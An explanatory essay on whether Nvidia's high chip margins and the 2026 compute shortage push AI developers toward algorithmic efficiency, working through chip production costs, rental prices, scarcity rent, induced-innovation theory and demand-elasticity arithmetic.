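# Do High AI Chip Margins Push Developers Toward Less Compute-Intensive Methods?

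## Compute, algorithmic efficiency and the argument about chip margins

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) train and run their models on specialised chips. One American company, Nvidia, supplies more than half of the computing power these chips provide, and it sells its chips for several times what they cost to make. Some economists think an expensive input gives people a reason to invent ways of using less of it, a hypothesis called induced innovation. If this holds for AI, expensive chips would push developers towards methods that need fewer of them, though high prices might also simply slow AI development.

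### Training, inference and AI chips

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the developer's software has the model predict the next word in a piece of text, compares the prediction with the actual word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as when it answers a user's question one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. A developer pays for a training run once, but pays for inference every time someone uses the model. It also pays for research, which includes many smaller training runs to test ideas. The industry calls all this calculation compute and measures it in operations (single additions or multiplications) or chip-hours (one chip running for one hour).

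Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying and adding large grids of numbers, and the graphics processing unit (GPU) suits this work by historical accident. *But China?* (O'Byrne, 2026) recounts that Nvidia started in 1993 with chips for video games, which must make thousands of small calculations at once to redraw a scene sixty times a second. Training needs the same kind of mathematics. But a chip also needs memory to hold the model's parameters, and fast links to the thousands of other chips training the same model. If the memory or the links are slow, the arithmetic units sit idle.

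Since chips differ in speed, analysts convert them to a common unit. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7 has a peak about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Real performance can fall well short of these peak specifications. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

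### Who makes, buys and rents the chips

Nvidia designs its chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures them. TSMC still cannot make enough to meet demand, according to *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026), a Bloomberg News report published by Fortune. Memory is also in short supply. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM, the type of memory AI chips depend on, and they have raised output but still cannot meet demand. Contract manufacturers assemble chips and memory into servers. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and buys them through partners such as Broadcom. Amazon has its Trainium line, and AMD and China's Huawei also sell AI chips.

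Most of this hardware goes to a few very large cloud and internet companies, called "hyperscalers". According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute. Google alone owns about a quarter of the world total, mostly in TPUs. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and compute rented abroad.

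Some of the companies whose research choices matter most rent almost all their compute. These include OpenAI and Anthropic, which are frontier developers, meaning that they train models at or near the highest current capability. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Nvidia's margin is only one part of the rent these two companies pay, which also covers the cloud company's profit, the building and the electricity. GPU-hour prices rose about 30% in the early months of 2026, and Epoch AI identifies OpenAI's and Anthropic's own rush for capacity as the most likely cause. Google's researchers mostly use chips that carry no Nvidia margin. A change in Nvidia's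 prices therefore affects some developers much more than others, and sometimes only after a delay.

Nvidia's market share depends on the measure. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) gives it about three-fifths of AI computing power. Michael Cembalest, a strategist at JPMorgan's asset management arm, put its share of revenue at 83% for 2023 to 2025, according to Eastmoney's *摩根大通分析师：英伟达AI算力合约份额从83%降至39%* (2026). The gap is probably due in part to Nvidia charging more per unit of computing than its rivals. Cembalest also found that Nvidia's GPUs make up only 39% of the future capacity that labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic have already contracted to buy. Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that the computing power of shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

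Software also protects Nvidia. Years before the AI boom, the company built CUDA, which lets programmers use GPUs for work other than graphics. A generation of researchers learned on it, and O'Byrne points out that this makes switching suppliers slow and expensive even where other chips exist.

### What counts as algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability a method yields per unit of compute. It rises when better algorithms, data or training techniques let a model reach the same capabilities with less computation (Epoch AI, *AI software progress*). Suppose a developer needs one million chip-hours, at $3 each, to train a model that scores 80% on some test. If a new training method reaches 80% with half a million chip-hours, on the same chips at the same utilization, algorithmic efficiency has doubled and the cost has fallen from $3 million to $1.5 million.

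The developer can keep the saving, or it can run the new method for the full million chip-hours and get a model that would have taken two million with the old method. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency centre on roughly threefold.

People often use "efficiency" for two other things that also lower costs. One is better use of a given chip. If engineers raise the share of a chip's theoretical capacity that does useful work from 15% to 30%, the same training run takes half the chip-hours, but the number of operations is unchanged and the algorithm is no better. Developers can also use number formats with fewer bits. A chip's peak speed usually varies inversely with the number of bits per number, so moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can roughly double the operations per second, with some loss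 of precision. Gains from better use of chips can be large. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of rated computing capacity was therefore doing about 1.8 times as much work, though some of that gain may come from better memory and networking in newer machines rather than from engineers making better use of the chips they already had.

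Developers can also use a smaller model, which costs less to run. They can train one with fewer parameters or distil one by training it on the outputs of a large model. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI attributes to the company's focus on the later stages of training on a smaller model. Distillation makes an existing capability cheaper, but someone must first train the large model.

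The three kinds of saving have different limits. Tuning can yield less than a sevenfold gain on a chip that runs at 15% of capacity. A distilled model's capability mostly follows that of frontier models. Better algorithms have no such obvious ceiling, and a developer can use them directly in its next and largest training run. Expensive chips could therefore lead developers to do a great deal of tuning and distilling and still add little to the capability of the best models.

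### From margins to capability

Stated as a chain, the argument runs:

1. A chip supplier with few rivals charges far more than its chips cost to make.
2. Developers therefore pay more for compute than they would if suppliers competed harder.
3. Because compute is dear, developers put more effort into methods that save it.
4. Those methods change the pace at which AI capability grows.

The third step is induced innovation. In the example above, the new method saves $1.5 million when a chip-hour costs $3. If the price rises by 15%, it saves $1.725 million, which may be enough to justify a research project that was not quite worth its cost before.

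The effect in the fourth step could go in either direction. With a fixed budget, a developer that faces a 15% price rise buys 13% less compute. To reach the same capability, it needs algorithmic efficiency 15% higher than it would otherwise have been. Capability grows faster if the higher price leads to a bigger improvement than that, and more slowly if the improvement is smaller. Evidence that developers did more efficiency research would not be enough to show which happened.

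Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, gave the clearest recent version of the argument in August 2026. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reprinted the column, and Revista Inversión ran a Spanish edition under Olson's byline, *Nvidia sacude Silicon Valley y obliga a pensar como China* (2026), dated August 26. Olson was responding to the Bloomberg News report, published a few days earlier, that server builders had told big customers that machines with Nvidia chips would in many cases cost over 15% more from early 2027 because memory had become expensive.

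Olson writes that an ordinary business might have absorbed the increase, but Nvidia, with a gross margin of 75% (the share of the price left after the direct cost of production), passed it on. Olson expects Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to keep buying chips but to have to use them more carefully, as Chinese developers such as DeepSeek learned to do under American export controls. Olson says they have room to do so, because AI firms use less than 15% of their GPUs' theoretical capacity when serving customers. Until now, buying more chips was easier than rewriting millions of lines of code in the middle of a race, particularly as Nvidia kept releasing new designs. Olson takes Nvidia's recent $6 billion purchase of licences from Poolside, a startup whose software directs data traffic between GPUs, as a sign that the company sees models that need less compute as a threat.

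This is a weaker test of the chain than it first appears. The price rise began with the memory makers, and the Bloomberg reporters read it as evidence of those companies' leverage. The rise makes compute more expensive but doesn't show that Nvidia's margin grew. The 15% figure comes from the founder of an AI chip startup, who has an interest in GPUs looking wasteful. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't necessarily mean waste, because memory speed often limits inference before arithmetic does. Olson also cites a $3.9 billion bond sale by Alphabet, Google's parent, as a hint that the tech giants are running short of cash. That is weak evidence, since Epoch AI puts the industry's yearly capital spending at close to $1 trillion.

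The comparison with China is also imperfect, because export controls make the best chips unavailable at any price, whereas a company facing a 15% increase can still buy them. And most of the savings Olson has in mind for American firms come from using existing chips better, not from better algorithms. The prediction could still be right. The new prices had not taken effect when Olson wrote, so there was no response to observe.

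Every step of the argument is open to objection. If TSMC and the memory makers cannot expand quickly, the price of compute reflects scarcity, and a cut in Nvidia's margin would mostly go to a cloud company or another firm in the supply chain. (A Wall Street Journal account of Nvidia financing its own customers, relayed in TechSpot's *Nvidia deliberately kept GPU prices high through circular financing deals, report claims*, would count against this objection.) Buyers can also change chips instead of methods. *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (Parekh, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to buy TPUs and that about $400 billion of Anthropic's computing commitments are tied to them. More efficient methods may also raise total compute use, since cheaper answers attract more questions. According to The AI Corner's *The Real Reason AI Costs Keep Rising*, the price of a million tokens fell 600-fold in under six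 years while spending rose. Finally, researchers test new methods by training models on the same expensive chips, so high prices can prevent some of the research they encourage.

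## How much chip suppliers' margins add to the price of compute

Nvidia's gross profit makes up roughly a third of a cloud company's cost of providing a chip-hour. That is a large share, but much less than a fourfold markup on its chips might suggest.

### From the factory to the price list

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the cost of one GPU from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which came to account for most AI chip spending during 2025. The largest item is high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast DRAM beside the processor, at $2,900. The two processor dies, which do the calculating, cost $900. Packaging, which joins the dies and memory on one base, costs $1,100. It sometimes fails and ruins the dies and memory, which adds about $1,000 to the cost of each working GPU. The circuit board, power delivery, assembly and testing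 account for the remaining $500 or so.

These are estimates, since Nvidia does not publish what it pays. Epoch AI gave each uncertain quantity a plausible range (for example, memory at $14 to $17 per gigabyte and 40% to 70% of dies working) and ran a simulation that repeatedly drew values from those ranges. The loss from failed packages could be from $420 to $1,700.

Buyers reportedly pay $30,000 to $40,000 for a B200, which gives a gross margin of around 80%. Nvidia's margin across all its sales is lower, probably because it sells most Blackwell chips inside servers and racks, along with other parts that earn less. It reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, up from 73.4% a year earlier. At 74.8%, Nvidia charges almost exactly four times what its products cost to produce. These margins don't count the cost of designing the chips. But the production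 cost already includes other companies' margins. The $2,900 for memory is what memory makers charge, which may be far more than they spend.

Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to between 71% and 72% in the next quarter, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). Its direct costs would rise from about $25 to about $28.50 per $100 of sales. The server price rise announced in August takes effect slightly later, and Fortune reports that it covers both Grace Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin servers. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs prompted Nvidia to revise its pricing for its 2028 fiscal year, which starts in early 2027.

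The effect of a 15% price rise on Nvidia's margin depends on how much its costs rise. Suppose a machine sells for $100 and costs Nvidia $25. If the price rises to $115 and the cost also rises by 15%, to $28.75, Nvidia keeps its 75% margin and earns $11.25 more per machine. If the cost instead rises by $15, to $40, Nvidia still earns $75 per machine, but its margin falls to about 65%. Nvidia's margin guidance falls between these two figures, but it mostly covers the months before the new prices apply. The first months of Vera Rubin production may also be unusually expensive, as Blackwell's were when many packages failed.

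### What a smaller margin would do to the cost of a chip-hour

The older H100 is the best chip for a worked example because estimates exist for both its purchase price and its hourly cost. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an early 2026 interview, Dylan Patel estimates that an H100 costs its owner $1.40 an hour. Patel founded SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the chip industry. His estimate covers the chip, server, networking, data centre, staff, spare parts and borrowing, spread over five years.

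Over five years, or 43,800 hours, the owner spends about $61,300 per chip. Epoch AI estimates that buyers paid $30,000 for an H100 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025, so the chip alone makes up 42% to 49% of the hourly cost. Nvidia's share is probably somewhat higher, since it also sells networking equipment and parts of the server.

A cruder calculation gives a similar answer. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to October, or about $430 billion at an annual rate. In a later interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel puts the industry's capital spending in 2026 at a little over $1 trillion. Nvidia would receive about two-fifths of that, though some of the spending pays for turbines and buildings for chips not yet made.

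Suppose Nvidia's gross margin fell from 75% to 50%. Price equals direct cost divided by one minus the margin, so a chip that costs a hypothetical $7,000 to make would sell for $28,000 at the higher margin ($7,000 ÷ 0.25) and $14,000 at the lower one ($7,000 ÷ 0.5). The table uses the 2024 purchase price, Patel's $1.40, and an assumed 60 cents an hour added by the cloud company.

| | Margin of 75% | Margin of 50% |
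|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's price for the chip | $28,000 | $14,000 |
| Chip, per hour over five years | $0.64 | $0.32 |
| All other costs, per hour | $0.76 | $0.76 |
| Cost of a chip-hour | $1.40 | $1.08 |
| Rental price | $2.00 | $1.68 |

Halving Nvidia's price would cut the cost of a chip-hour by only 23% and the rental price by 16%. If Nvidia sold the chip for $7,000, at no gross profit, an hour would still cost 92 cents, 34% less than at the original price. The percentage fall in the hourly cost equals the percentage fall in Nvidia's price multiplied by Nvidia's share of that cost. If that share were 60%, halving the price would cut the hourly cost by 30%.

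The same arithmetic applies to price rises. If a server accounts for 60% of the cost of a chip-hour, a 15% increase in its price adds 9% to that cost. An owner who keeps a chip for seven years spreads its price over more hours, so the margin adds less to the cost of each one. Google and Amazon buy their in-house chips close to cost, so the calculation barely applies to that part of their compute.

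### Markup and scarcity rent

In the table, the cloud company passes Nvidia's whole price cut on to its customers. Whether a real cloud company would do so depends on why chips are expensive.

Suppose first that TSMC and the memory makers could supply as many parts as Nvidia wanted, at a constant cost. Nvidia would be choosing to sell fewer chips in order to charge more for each. A textbook monopolist sets its price so that its margin equals one divided by the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. A margin of 75% implies an elasticity of 1.33. If this elasticity also held for large price changes, Nvidia would sell about two and a half times as many chips at half the price.

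Suppose instead that the chip factories are already running at full capacity. Halving Nvidia's price adds no chips, and developers still bid as much as before for the available hours, so an H100 that rents for $2.40 an hour continues to rent for $2.40. The cloud company's profit rises from $1.00 to $1.32 an hour. The high price is then a scarcity rent, which is income earned because supply cannot expand quickly, and Nvidia's margin only affects who collects it.

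Prices in 2026 fit the second case much better. According to Dylan Patel, Nvidia's new chips triple or quadruple performance every two years or so, while their price rises by 50% to 100%. If Nvidia could make unlimited numbers of them, an H100 that rented for $2 in 2024 should have rented for about $1 in 2026. But AI labs were signing two- to three-year contracts for H100s at as much as $2.40. Meanwhile, Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips bought 91% more performance in 2025 than in 2024. Old chips would not have held their rental value if buyers could have had all the new ones they wanted. Patel argues that H100s held their value because renters pay for what a chip can earn, and an H100 produces more and better tokens with GPT-5.4 than it did with GPT-4.

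Newer chips also became more expensive to rent. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote later in 2026 that spot prices, which are for short-notice rentals, had risen more than 40% from a low in February. Google was reportedly paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 Blackwell GPUs, or about $11.20 per GPU-hour, roughly twice the spot price. At that rate, five months' rent covers the purchase price of a $40,000 GPU.

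Analysts also price compute by the electrical power it draws. Dylan Patel estimates that a megawatt of AI computing usually rents for $10 million to $15 million a year, but that SpaceX charged Anthropic and Google $25 million to $40 million. At those prices SpaceX could recover its whole investment in about a year. Nvidia evidently sold SpaceX the chips for much less than they turned out to be worth, which is hard to explain if chips are scarce because of Nvidia's price. But part of the premium was for a working data centre that Google could use at once, since buildings and power are also scarce.

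SpaceX's prices are also far from typical. Dylan Patel expects most compute to keep renting for less than $20 million per megawatt even at the end of 2027. An ordinary cloud company must find a customer before it builds, because lenders want a signed contract, and that customer can bargain. SpaceX and Meta can pay for data centres themselves and wait for a customer who urgently needs compute.

### Why supply responds slowly

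Dwarkesh Patel estimates that the computing capacity available to AI grows about threefold a year, the product of three factors. Better chip technology contributes 1.4 and new factories contribute 1.2. The largest factor, 1.8, comes from shifting advanced wafers (the silicon discs on which TSMC prints chips) from other devices to AI chips. These are rough numbers from a blog post that Patel wrote in two hours.

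A lower Nvidia margin would do little for any of the three sources of growth. Chip technology would improve at much the same pace. New factories need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Patel expects the supply of these machines to limit construction until at least 2030. Wafers go to AI because AI companies outbid makers of other devices for them, so a less profitable Nvidia would, if anything, have less to bid with. This last source of growth will also run out soon, because AI's share of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers is on course to rise from 60% to 86% by the end of 2027. Without it, growth would be about 1.7-fold a year.

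Extra factory capacity would be very profitable. In the later interview, Dwarkesh Patel put the investment needed to make a gigawatt of chips a year at about $6 billion, based on an AI model's analysis of SemiAnalysis's data on factory equipment. A gigawatt of computing rents for $10 billion to $15 billion a year. Dylan Patel agreed that suppliers will expand, but said that demand takes years to reach the far end of the supply chain. Carl Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for ASML's machines, had only recently accepted that it would need to equip 100 machines a year by the end of the decade. Dylan Patel expects the world to add 30 gigawatts of AI computing in 2026, 50 in 2027 and about 70 in 2028.

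The extra profit from scarcity shifts between suppliers. According to Dylan Patel, memory makers earned almost nothing from AI in 2023 but now capture far more of the value than TSMC, because they raised their prices faster than TSMC did. Nvidia's guidance may reflect a similar shift. The company expects its margin to shrink by about three percentage points shortly before its servers become 15% more expensive. Compute can therefore become more expensive while Nvidia's margin falls, if memory makers take the difference.

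### Nvidia's influence over supply

But factory owners build for the orders they expect, and Nvidia places some of the largest. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia takes 63% to 70% of TSMC's capacity for the type of packaging that AI chips need. If Nvidia orders cautiously, its suppliers build less, and a few years later there is a shortage that looks like a purely physical limit on production. Nvidia has some reason to be cautious, since a glut would lower the price of every chip it sells. It can also reserve capacity that rivals would have used. On this view, the shortage of 2026 is partly a result of Nvidia's dominance, and stronger competition in earlier years would have led to more chips.

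Nvidia's contracts are large enough to make this plausible. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Nvidia's supply agreements run to the end of the decade. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026) reports that its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. The Wall Street Journal's account of Nvidia financing its own customers to keep GPU prices high also supports this.

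Nvidia raised its commitments by 40% in three months, which a company trying to hold back output would be unlikely to do. It also announced plans with packaging, testing and circuit-board companies to expand their production. The same contracts could still shut out rivals, and it is difficult to tell from the totals how much of the $390 billion pays for new capacity and how much reserves capacity that would have existed anyway.

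Nvidia could probably do more to expand chip supply. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter to October, while Dylan Patel thinks that $10 billion for Carl Zeiss, which makes optics for lithography machines, would ease one of the tightest bottlenecks. Nvidia might hold back even without monopoly power, because more lithography machines would also help Google and AMD, and Nvidia would pay the full cost for only part of the benefit. A smaller chip company would have even less reason to pay.

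A sudden cut in Nvidia's margin in 2026 or 2027 would probably add few chips to the supply and mostly enrich whoever held the chips. Over five years or more, competition that lowered the margin could also lead to more factories, which would make compute cheaper for developers.

### What an hour of compute earns

For the most successful developers, additional compute is worth more than its price. Dylan Patel estimates that Anthropic's revenue has reached as much as $50 million a year per megawatt, against a rental cost of $10 million to $15 million. If Anthropic could rent as much compute as it wanted at that price, it would add capacity until the last megawatt earned no more than it cost. Because it can't, another megawatt is worth more to it than the rental price. Economists call the amount that one more unit of compute would earn the shadow value of compute.

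Because of this difference, the reward for saving compute depends on what the developer does with the compute it saves. Suppose a new method lets a service that uses 100 megawatts do the same work with 50. If the developer gives up the other 50, it saves $500 million to $750 million a year in rental payments. If it uses them to serve more customers at $50 million per megawatt, it earns another $2.5 billion. Halving Nvidia's price would reduce the rental savings by perhaps a fifth, and only if cloud companies passed the cut on. It would not change the extra earnings. A developer that can sell the extra capacity therefore has a strong reason to save compute whatever Nvidia charges.

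The $50 million is one analyst's estimate of the highest average Anthropic has earned per megawatt. An extra megawatt would earn less than that if Anthropic had to cut its prices to find customers for it. The prices Anthropic and Google paid SpaceX are better evidence, because a company has little reason to pay $25 million or $40 million for a megawatt unless it expects to get at least that much value from it. Those prices are still two to three times the usual price.

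Developers also give up revenue to do research. Dylan Patel estimates that the leading labs use only about 40% of their compute to serve customers, although compute used that way brings in $30 million to $40 million per megawatt. The labs presumably think the rest is worth at least as much in research and training.

The gap between what compute costs and what it earns developers may not last. Dwarkesh Patel expects compute to become much more expensive, since Anthropic's revenue has been growing tenfold a year and its compute only threefold. SpaceX has shown that an owner of spare chips can capture a large part of the gap between price and value. If others follow, developers will pay much closer to what compute earns them, and most of the increase will be scarcity rent rather than a higher Nvidia markup.

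A university group or a startup with no customers, by contrast, gives up no revenue when it uses a chip-hour inefficiently, so its main cost is the rental price, including whatever part of that price is Nvidia's margin. But such groups use a shrinking share of the world's new compute. Dylan Patel estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic took about 30% of the capacity added in 2026, and that contracts already signed could give them 40% to 50% in 2027.

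## When dearer compute makes efficiency research pay

When the price of compute rises, each saved chip-hour is worth more, but developers also buy fewer chip-hours. Efficiency research becomes more valuable only if their total spending on compute increases.

### Hicks and Acemoglu on expensive inputs

The theory of induced innovation began with the British economist John Hicks (1932), who asked in *The Theory of Wages* why so many more inventions seemed to save labour than capital. He answered that Europe's capital had grown faster than its workforce for centuries, which made labour relatively expensive. He argued that a change in relative prices is "a spur to invention" of ways to use less of the input that has become more expensive.

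Hicks called inventions that respond to prices "induced" and all others "autonomous". He could not tell the two apart by observation, so he assumed that autonomous inventions favour labour and capital about equally and attributed the surplus of labour-saving inventions to prices. Similarly, algorithmic efficiency in AI roughly triples every year, but nobody can observe how fast it would have grown if chips had been cheap.

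Some induced inventions pay only at the new prices, while others would have paid at the old ones if anyone had thought of them. An AI method that pays only because chips are expensive offsets only part of the harm from the high price. A method can leave a developer better off than cheap chips would have only if it would have been worth using even at the lower price. Hicks thought such inventions were uncommon and expected them mostly in industries that had long kept to old methods. AI is hardly such an industry, but if Olson's figure of less than 15% for GPU use reflects waste, there may be some neglected savings of this kind.

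A dollar saved on electricity is worth as much to a company as a dollar saved on chips, so the incentive to use either more efficiently depends on how much the company spends on it, not on its price alone. Hémous and Olsen (2021), in *Directed Technical Change in Labor and Environmental Economics*, trace this point to a 1964 paper by Kennedy, which linked the incentive to improve an input to that input's share of total cost. If companies respond to a higher price by using much less of an input, its share can fall, and so can the incentive to improve it.

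In *Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu (2002) models this with two opposing forces. The price effect leads inventors to favour the scarce input, because whatever it produces sells for more. The market-size effect leads them to favour the abundant input, because more people will use an invention that works with it. The balance depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how readily companies replace one input with the other when relative prices change.

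In Hémous and Olsen's version of the model, the inputs are two kinds of labour. With compute (C) and all other inputs (L) in their place, and existing technology held fixed, the reward for improving compute relative to the reward for improving everything else is proportional to

(C / L)^((σ − 1) / σ)

Suppose the supply of compute halves. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1 and the relative reward for compute-saving research doubles. If σ is 1, the reward stays the same. If σ is 2, the exponent is 0.5 and the reward falls by 29%, because companies have moved to other inputs and there is less compute left to make more efficient. So scarcity encourages inventors to save compute only when companies find compute hard to replace.

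Even then, the push may be temporary. Hémous and Olsen describe a version of the model in which energy is hard to replace and its price is constant. Research eventually goes entirely to other inputs, because energy-saving inventions have made energy services cheap. If compute works the same way, a chip markup that stays at four would speed up efficiency research only for a while, though the resulting improvements in methods would be permanent.

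These results are about the direction of research. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, instead asked whether scarcity increases technological progress overall. He found that scarce labour encourages progress if new technology lowers the value of an extra worker, and discourages it if new technology raises that value. For AI, the equivalent question is whether a better algorithm makes an extra chip-hour more or less useful. A company that answers a fixed number of customer queries needs fewer chips when its algorithms improve, but one that could use the same improvement to automate office work might want more.

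### What a 1% efficiency gain is worth

Standard price theory gives a simple rule for a single developer. The worked example below illustrates that rule and is not an estimate of how any real developer behaves.

1. Let P be the price of a unit of compute and A the developer's algorithmic efficiency. A unit of effective compute then costs P/A.
2. If A rises by 1%, the developer can do everything it did before for about 1% less. The improvement is therefore worth about 1% of its compute bill. The developer may also buy some extra effective compute now that it is cheaper, but those extra units are worth barely more than they cost, so they add almost nothing to the gain.
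3. Let ε be the price elasticity of compute demand, the percentage by which demand for effective compute rises when its cost falls by 1%. If P rises by 1%, the developer buys ε% less, and its bill changes by about (1 − ε)%.

With an elasticity of 0.4, for example, a 1% price rise increases the compute bill by 0.6%, so an efficiency gain of a given size is worth 0.6% more. With an elasticity above one, the bill shrinks. For larger price changes at a constant elasticity, the new bill is the old one multiplied by (new price ÷ old price)^(1 − ε), where ε is the elasticity.

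For a developer that spends $10 billion a year on 5 billion chip-hours at $2 each, a 1% efficiency gain is worth $100 million a year. The table shows what happens if the price doubles to $4.

| Elasticity | Chip-hours bought | Compute bill | Value of a 1% efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 billion | $14.1 billion | $141 million |
| 1 | 2.5 billion | $10 billion | $100 million |
| 1.5 | 1.8 billion | $7.1 billion | $71 million |

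The earlier example, in which a 15% price rise made a saving 15% more valuable, assumed an elasticity of zero, meaning the developer trained the same model whatever the price.

Realistic changes in Nvidia's margin have much smaller effects than a doubled price. In the earlier example, halving what Nvidia charges cut the rental price of an H100 by 16%. That cut would make an efficiency gain worth 8% less at an elasticity of 0.5 and 9% more at 1.5. The server price rise planned for 2027 might add 9% to the cost of a chip-hour, which would raise the value of an efficiency gain by about 4% at an elasticity of 0.5 and lower it by about 4% at 1.5.

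The rule holds only if the developer can buy as much compute as it wants at the going price and the new method reduces all of its compute use by the same percentage. Many methods help only with training or only with inference. If rivals copy the method, competition will force developers to pass part of the saving on to customers. Copying reduces the reward at any chip price, but it doesn't by itself determine whether the reward rises when chips become more expensive.

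The effect also depends on which developers pay the higher price. If chips became more expensive for OpenAI alone, it would lose customers to rivals and cut its compute use sharply. If chips became more expensive for every developer, they could all raise their prices and each would lose fewer customers. Nvidia's margin falls between these cases because it affects most developers but not much of Google's compute.

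### When the research itself needs compute

Researchers have to test their ideas on the same chips. Let s be compute's share of the cost of efficiency research, and let ε be the elasticity. A 1% rise in the price of compute raises the cost of a given project by s% and the value of its result by (1 − ε)%, so the return on the project improves only if ε is less than 1 − s. If compute is half the research cost, the elasticity must be below 0.5, not just below one.

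Suppose a project costs $80 million and yields the 1% gain from the table. If compute makes up a fifth of its cost, doubling the price of compute raises that cost to $96 million. At an elasticity of 0.5, the result is worth $141 million a year, and the project has become a better investment: each dollar now returns $1.47 a year instead of $1.25. If compute makes up half the cost, the project costs $120 million and each dollar returns only $1.18. (The threshold is exact only for small price changes. When the price doubles and the experiments stay the same, compute becomes a larger share of the cost, which makes the test harder to pass.)

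Researchers can reduce the effect by running smaller experiments or spending longer on theory. The extent to which they can do this is disputed, as is the size of s in practice. But s is probably rising, because AI models now do some of the research. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten some of the company's kernels, the low-level programs that run on the chips, and designed and run hundreds of experiments to speed up inference. When a model does work that an engineer used to do, spending on compute replaces some spending on wages. If AI did all the research, s would be close to one, and more expensive compute would discourage efficiency research at almost any elasticity.

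### Fixed budgets and rationed chips

Some developers set their compute budget before they know how much compute it will buy. A laboratory with a $10 billion budget spends $10 billion whether a chip-hour costs $2 or $4, so its price elasticity of demand for compute is exactly one. At either price, a 1% efficiency gain is worth as much to it as another $100 million of compute. But the higher price makes its experiments more expensive, so the return on efficiency research falls.

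This calculation could understate the incentive. A laboratory that has lost half its compute may need another $100 million more urgently than before, particularly if it can no longer afford to train a competitive model. Budgets also rarely stay fixed for long, because developers raise money from investors who respond to the potential returns on compute.

The rule changes more when developers can't buy all the compute they want, as in the 2026 shortage. In *There's not enough AI*, Tunguz quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as expecting that shortage to last through 2027.

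Suppose a developer pays $10 billion for all the compute it can get, and an extra unit would earn three times its price. A 1% efficiency gain is like having 1% more compute, so it is worth $300 million. If the supplier raises its price by half, the developer's bill grows to $15 billion, but it still uses every chip and a 1% gain is still worth $300 million. The extra $5 billion moves from the developer to the supplier. The increase affects the developer's research only if the new price exceeds the shadow value of compute (what an extra unit would earn) or leaves the developer short of cash.

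A smaller chip ration does change the incentive. If a developer gets half as many chips, the value of a 1% gain follows the same formula as in Acemoglu's model, with the elasticity ε in place of σ. That value doubles to $600 million if ε is 0.5 and falls to about $210 million if ε is 2. Export controls can therefore give developers a reason to economise on compute that a higher Nvidia margin would not.

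OpenAI's 2026 work fits the rationed case well. OpenAI says its new kernels helped cut the full cost of serving the model by 20%. If that figure applies equally to chip time, the same machines can produce 25% more output. OpenAI presented the work as part of meeting demand, which it said required more compute and better use of it.

### What efficiency does to total compute use

The elasticity also determines whether better methods reduce the total compute developers use. An early version of this question was about coal. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI tokens, recounts that the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines made power from coal cheaper and therefore more widely used. Economists call this extra use rebound, or the Jevons paradox if it is large enough to raise total consumption.

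When algorithmic efficiency, A, rises by 1%, demand for effective compute rises by ε%, but each unit of it needs 1% less physical compute. Total compute use therefore changes by about (ε − 1)%. If the developer with 5 billion chip-hours doubles its algorithmic efficiency while the chip price stays the same, it needs only 2.5 billion to do the same work as before. With an elasticity of 0.5, it uses 3.5 billion, so rebound cancels about 40% of the expected saving. With an elasticity of 1, it still uses 5 billion, and with 1.5, it uses 7.1 billion.

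Hicks wrote in 1932 that the resources an invention frees go into making more of the same product if demand for it is elastic, and into other products if it is not. The answer to Acemoglu's question about the value of an extra unit also depends on ε. In this simple model, a better algorithm lowers the value of an extra chip-hour if ε is below one and raises it if ε is above one.

If developers can buy freely at the market price, expensive chips push them towards efficiency only when the elasticity is below one, and efficiency leads them to buy more chips only when it is above one. Both effects can therefore occur only among different buyers or in different periods.

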